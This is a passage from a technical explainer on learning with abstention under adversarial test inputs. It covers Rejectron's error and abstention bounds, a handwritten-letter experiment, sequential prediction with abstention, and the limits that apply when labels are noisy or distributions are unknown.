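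The error guarantee follows from the stopping rule. The correct rule agrees with h on every training example, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If h still erred on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the correct rule would disagree with h on all of those inputs, and the algorithm could not stop. This argument holds for any batch, regardless of what the attacker knows.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so with ε = 5 percent there are fewer than 20 rounds. Rejectron never abstains on a training example. The natural inputs in the batch come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a region that is defined by a few simple rules and contains every training example is unlikely to exclude many natural inputs.

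Ordinary training can carry out step 2 if it reliably finds the rule with the fewest errors. The learner builds an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled by h, and one copy of each remaining test input, with the opposite of h's label. A rule that disagrees with h on even one training example makes n + 1 errors there, more than it could avoid on all n test inputs. The rule with the fewest errors therefore agrees with h on the training data and disagrees with it as often as possible on the remaining test inputs.

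### How much data the guarantee needs

The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the class of rules is. The usual measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every possible combination of labels. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2 because they can label any two numbers in all four ways but can't label three numbers in increasing order "positive, negative, positive".

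For Rejectron, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that both the error rate on the batch and the abstention rate on nature's inputs are, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

ε = √(2d · log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n.

The table gives this limit for δ = 1 percent.

| VC dimension d | Training examples n | Limit on each rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 6.5% |
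| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 65% |

Even the better limits allow many errors. With a limit of 7.6 percent, a batch of 10,000 inputs could contain up to 760 confident errors. The guarantee caps only the share of errors, so the worst-case risk can still be 1.

Apart from the logarithm, the limit is proportional to √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as much data. When training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the corresponding rate is d/n, so twice as much data is enough to halve it. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on √(d/n) for every class, apart from logarithmic factors.

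In the proof, the ordinary inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 80,000, all equally likely, and the correct rule labels exactly two of them positive, both among the first 400. The attacker draws test inputs only from those 400. With 10,000 training examples, the learner has seen about 47 of the 400 and must either label or abstain on each of the other 353 or so.

- If it abstains on them, it abstains on 353 of the 80,000 ordinary inputs, or 0.44 percent.
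- If it answers "negative", it gets an average of 0.44 percent of the attacker's inputs wrong, because about 88 percent of the time each positive number is among those it hasn't seen.
- If it answers "positive", it gets most of the attacker's inputs wrong.

The batch doesn't help because all 400 numbers are equally common in it. With four times as much training data, a similar construction still forces a loss of 0.22 percent, which is half the earlier loss, as expected if the loss falls with the square root of the amount of data. A related proof shows that the batch also has to contain on the order of d/ε² inputs, so a learner can't make up for a small batch with more training data.

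### A test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of the idea on images of eight lower-case letters. They trained on 56,000 images and used two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each test set consisted of ordinary images. In the first set, the other half came from an attacker who found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel in each copy by at most 4 steps out of 256. In the second set, the other half consisted of capital letters.

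For comparison they ran SelectiveNet, which learns its abstention rule in training, before any test inputs arrive.

| Test inputs | SelectiveNet's abstention rate | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half capital letters | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Half repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet coped well with the capitals but not with the repeated errors. (The 76.78 percent can't be a share of all its answers. That would mean about 28,000 errors, but the set had only 24,000 attacked images and SelectiveNet hardly ever erred on ordinary ones. It may refer to the attacked half alone.)

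The simplified method trains a second model to tell training images from test images, and abstains on those that clearly look like test images. It doesn't use the labels, so it works with any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues plot its results for a range of thresholds and report that a suitable one gave both few abstentions on ordinary letters and few errors on each test set.

This confirms that looking at the batch can stop an attack that defeats a fixed rule. But the attack used thousands of near-identical copies, which are easy to recognise, and the attacker did not try to evade the second model. The proof covers attackers who do adapt, but only for the full algorithm. The experiment ran a single round, with no guarantee of finding the best model.

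### When inputs arrive one at a time

A moderation team can check a day's uploads together, but a self-driving car has to respond to each image as it comes. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a learner that receives T inputs one by one. In each round, the attacker either inserts an input or lets nature draw one from a fixed distribution. The learner answers or abstains and then sees the correct label, but nobody tells it who chose the input. Its total loss is

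confident errors on all inputs + abstentions on nature's inputs.

Abstaining on inserted inputs adds nothing to the loss, so an attacker can't increase the loss just by inserting more of them. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, points out that the learner can never calculate its own loss, because it has no information about which abstentions count. An operator of such a system would have the same problem.

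Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the correct label is positive above some unknown cut-off. A learner that must always answer can be wrong in every round, because the attacker can keep choosing numbers between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive. A learner that abstains in that gap never makes an error. After n of nature's inputs, the next one falls in the gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than all the others on its side, and the probability of this is at most 2/(n + 1). Inputs inserted by the attacker can only narrow the gap, so over 10,000 rounds the learner makes at most about 19 wrong abstentions on average.

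Abstaining whenever two possible rules disagree doesn't work for intervals. Until a positive example appears, a short interval could contain any new number, so the learner would abstain every time. The learner does better if it answers "negative" for numbers between two known negatives. If that answer is wrong, it has located the interval and won't make the same kind of error again.

Goel and colleagues build this willingness to learn from errors into a general algorithm for a learner that knows nature's distribution. The algorithm keeps track of the rules that fit all the labels so far and calculates the probability that they can label k random inputs in every possible way. This probability measures how much the learner still has to find out. For each new input, the algorithm calculates what the probability would become under each label. If it would stay at 60 percent or more of its current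 value under both labels, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise it chooses the label that would leave the probability higher. If that choice is wrong, the probability falls below 60 percent of its previous value, so the learner can't make many errors before little uncertainty remains. The algorithm starts with k equal to the VC dimension and lowers k as the probability becomes very small.

The published limits are d² log T errors and 6d wrong abstentions on average, however many inputs the attacker inserts. For d = 2 and T = 10,000, the limits are about 37 errors and 12 wrong abstentions. Heinzler later corrected inaccuracies in the proofs.

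### The cost of not knowing nature's distribution

A real learner rarely knows the distribution of its ordinary inputs. For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues gave an algorithm that works without this knowledge, but its total loss grows roughly as √T instead of log T. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that no algorithm can avoid this growth without knowing the distribution.

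For T = 10,000, the construction divides the rounds into about 100 blocks of 100. Each block has its own set of 100 possible inputs, exactly one of them positive, and the block's inputs are drawn at random from that set. Nature supplies one block, chosen at random, and the attacker supplies the others, but all the blocks look alike to the learner.

If the learner always abstains, it abstains on all 100 of nature's inputs. If it answers "negative" until it has seen a block's positive input, it makes an error in about 63 of the blocks, because each block's positive input has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of appearing. Mixing the two strategies doesn't avoid the loss, because an abstention has a 1 in 100 chance of falling on one of nature's inputs and a "negative" answer has about the same chance of being wrong. A learner that knew nature's distribution could abstain freely in the attacker's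 99 blocks and would make at most one error in the remaining block.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extended this result to unequal numbers of errors and abstentions. For some class with a VC dimension of 1, whatever the learner and whatever the value of a from 0 to 1, an attacker can force an average of at least T^a/32 errors or at least T^(1−a)/2 wrong abstentions. The table shows what this means for T = 10,000.

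| a | T^a | T^(1−a) | What the attacker can force, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 10 | 1,000 | 0.3 errors or 500 wrong abstentions |
| ½ | 100 | 100 | 3 errors or 50 wrong abstentions |
| ¾ | 1,000 | 10 | 31 errors or 5 wrong abstentions |

With a = ½, both numbers are on the order of 100. With the exact constants, a learner that averages fewer than 3 errors against every attacker must average at least 50 wrong abstentions against at least one attacker. For classes with VC dimension 1, an existing algorithm keeps errors to 2T^a and wrong abstentions to T^(1−a) log T, so the trade-off can't be much worse than this limit.

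Less is certain for more flexible classes. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, Edelman and Goel proved a total loss that grows roughly as T^(2/3). Yu and Blanchard's algorithm, AbstainBoost, works for any class with a finite VC dimension. It makes on the order of T^(3a) errors and T^(1−a) wrong abstentions, with the abstentions also multiplied by a factor that depends on d and log T. At a = ¼, both powers equal T^(3/4), which is 1,000 for T = 10,000. But the extra factor is at least 40 at that T, so the limit on wrong abstentions exceeds the number of rounds and is not useful.

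AbstainBoost also combines a separate learner for every way of choosing and labelling a large subset of the rounds, and there are far too many of these learners to run. For the most general classes, its guarantee covers only attackers who fix their inputs in advance. It is still unknown whether any algorithm can achieve such a guarantee for all these classes against attackers who adapt.

### What separates these results from image classifiers

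The guarantees above assume that the correct rule belongs to a known class with a limited VC dimension. In the bird-or-bicycle task, the correct label is whatever a panel of people agrees on, and nobody has described a simple class that contains the panel's rule. A neural network may approximate that rule, but a network flexible enough to fit any labelling of its n training images belongs to a class with a VC dimension of at least n, which puts Rejectron's limit above 100 percent.

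In the agnostic case, where no rule in the class is exactly right, some errors or abstentions are unavoidable however much data the learner has. Suppose ten rare inputs each make up 1 percent of the training data, and all ten are labeled "negative", but one of these labels is wrong. The attacker submits only these ten, equally often. If the learner abstains on all of them, it abstains on 10 percent of ordinary inputs. If it answers "negative" on all of them, it gets 10 percent of the attacker's inputs wrong. Any mixture of the two also adds up to 10 percent, so wrong labels on 1 percent of the data cause a 10 percent loss. In general, if the best rule has an error rate of η on the training distribution, the unavoidable loss can be of the order of √η.

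Algorithms achieve even weaker guarantees in this case. If one rule is wrong on at most 1 percent of both training and test inputs, Rejectron's upper limits approach 30 percent for errors and 57 percent for abstentions as the data grow, and the learner must know the 1 percent figure in advance. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) proves a better limit for certain well-behaved training distributions. If the rule is again wrong on at most 1 percent of inputs and the learner abstains on at most 10 percent of ordinary inputs, the error rate is at most about 21 percent. A typical image classifier that gets a few percent of ordinary images wrong would still have no useful guarantee. Heinzler analysed noisy labels for learners that receive inputs one at a time, but only for a single cut-off on a line.

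These methods also need information that may not be available. Rejectron needs a large batch of inputs before it answers any of them, so it suits a daily check of uploaded images better than driving a car. The algorithms that handle one input at a time instead need prompt, correct labels, though some need them only for the inputs they answer. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using their method to make up for unrepresentative training data. A face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people may abstain far more often on everyone else, and the right remedy is to collect better data.

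Finally, Rejectron needs training to find the rule with the fewest errors. Neural network training usually finds a good rule, but not necessarily the best one. If it misses the rule that would have exposed a cluster of errors, Rejectron stops too early and the guarantee fails. Finding the best rule is NP-hard even for very simple classes, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. They also prove that letting a learner reject a whole batch instead of single inputs makes the problem computationally easier by at most a modest factor.

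Faster algorithms exist for training inputs with a convenient distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first efficient PQ learners for several basic classes, including rules with a flat boundary, when the training inputs follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution or are uniformly random strings of bits. Photographs follow neither distribution. The method abstains in regions where test inputs are far more common than training inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues refined this filtering and extended it to more complex logical rules.

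Klivans and colleagues found another way to efficiently learn rules with a flat boundary. It works for any training distribution, provided that, before receiving the test batch, the learner can get the correct labels for inputs it chooses. People could provide such labels for images, but the proof relies on the flat boundary, and no comparable result exists for deep networks.
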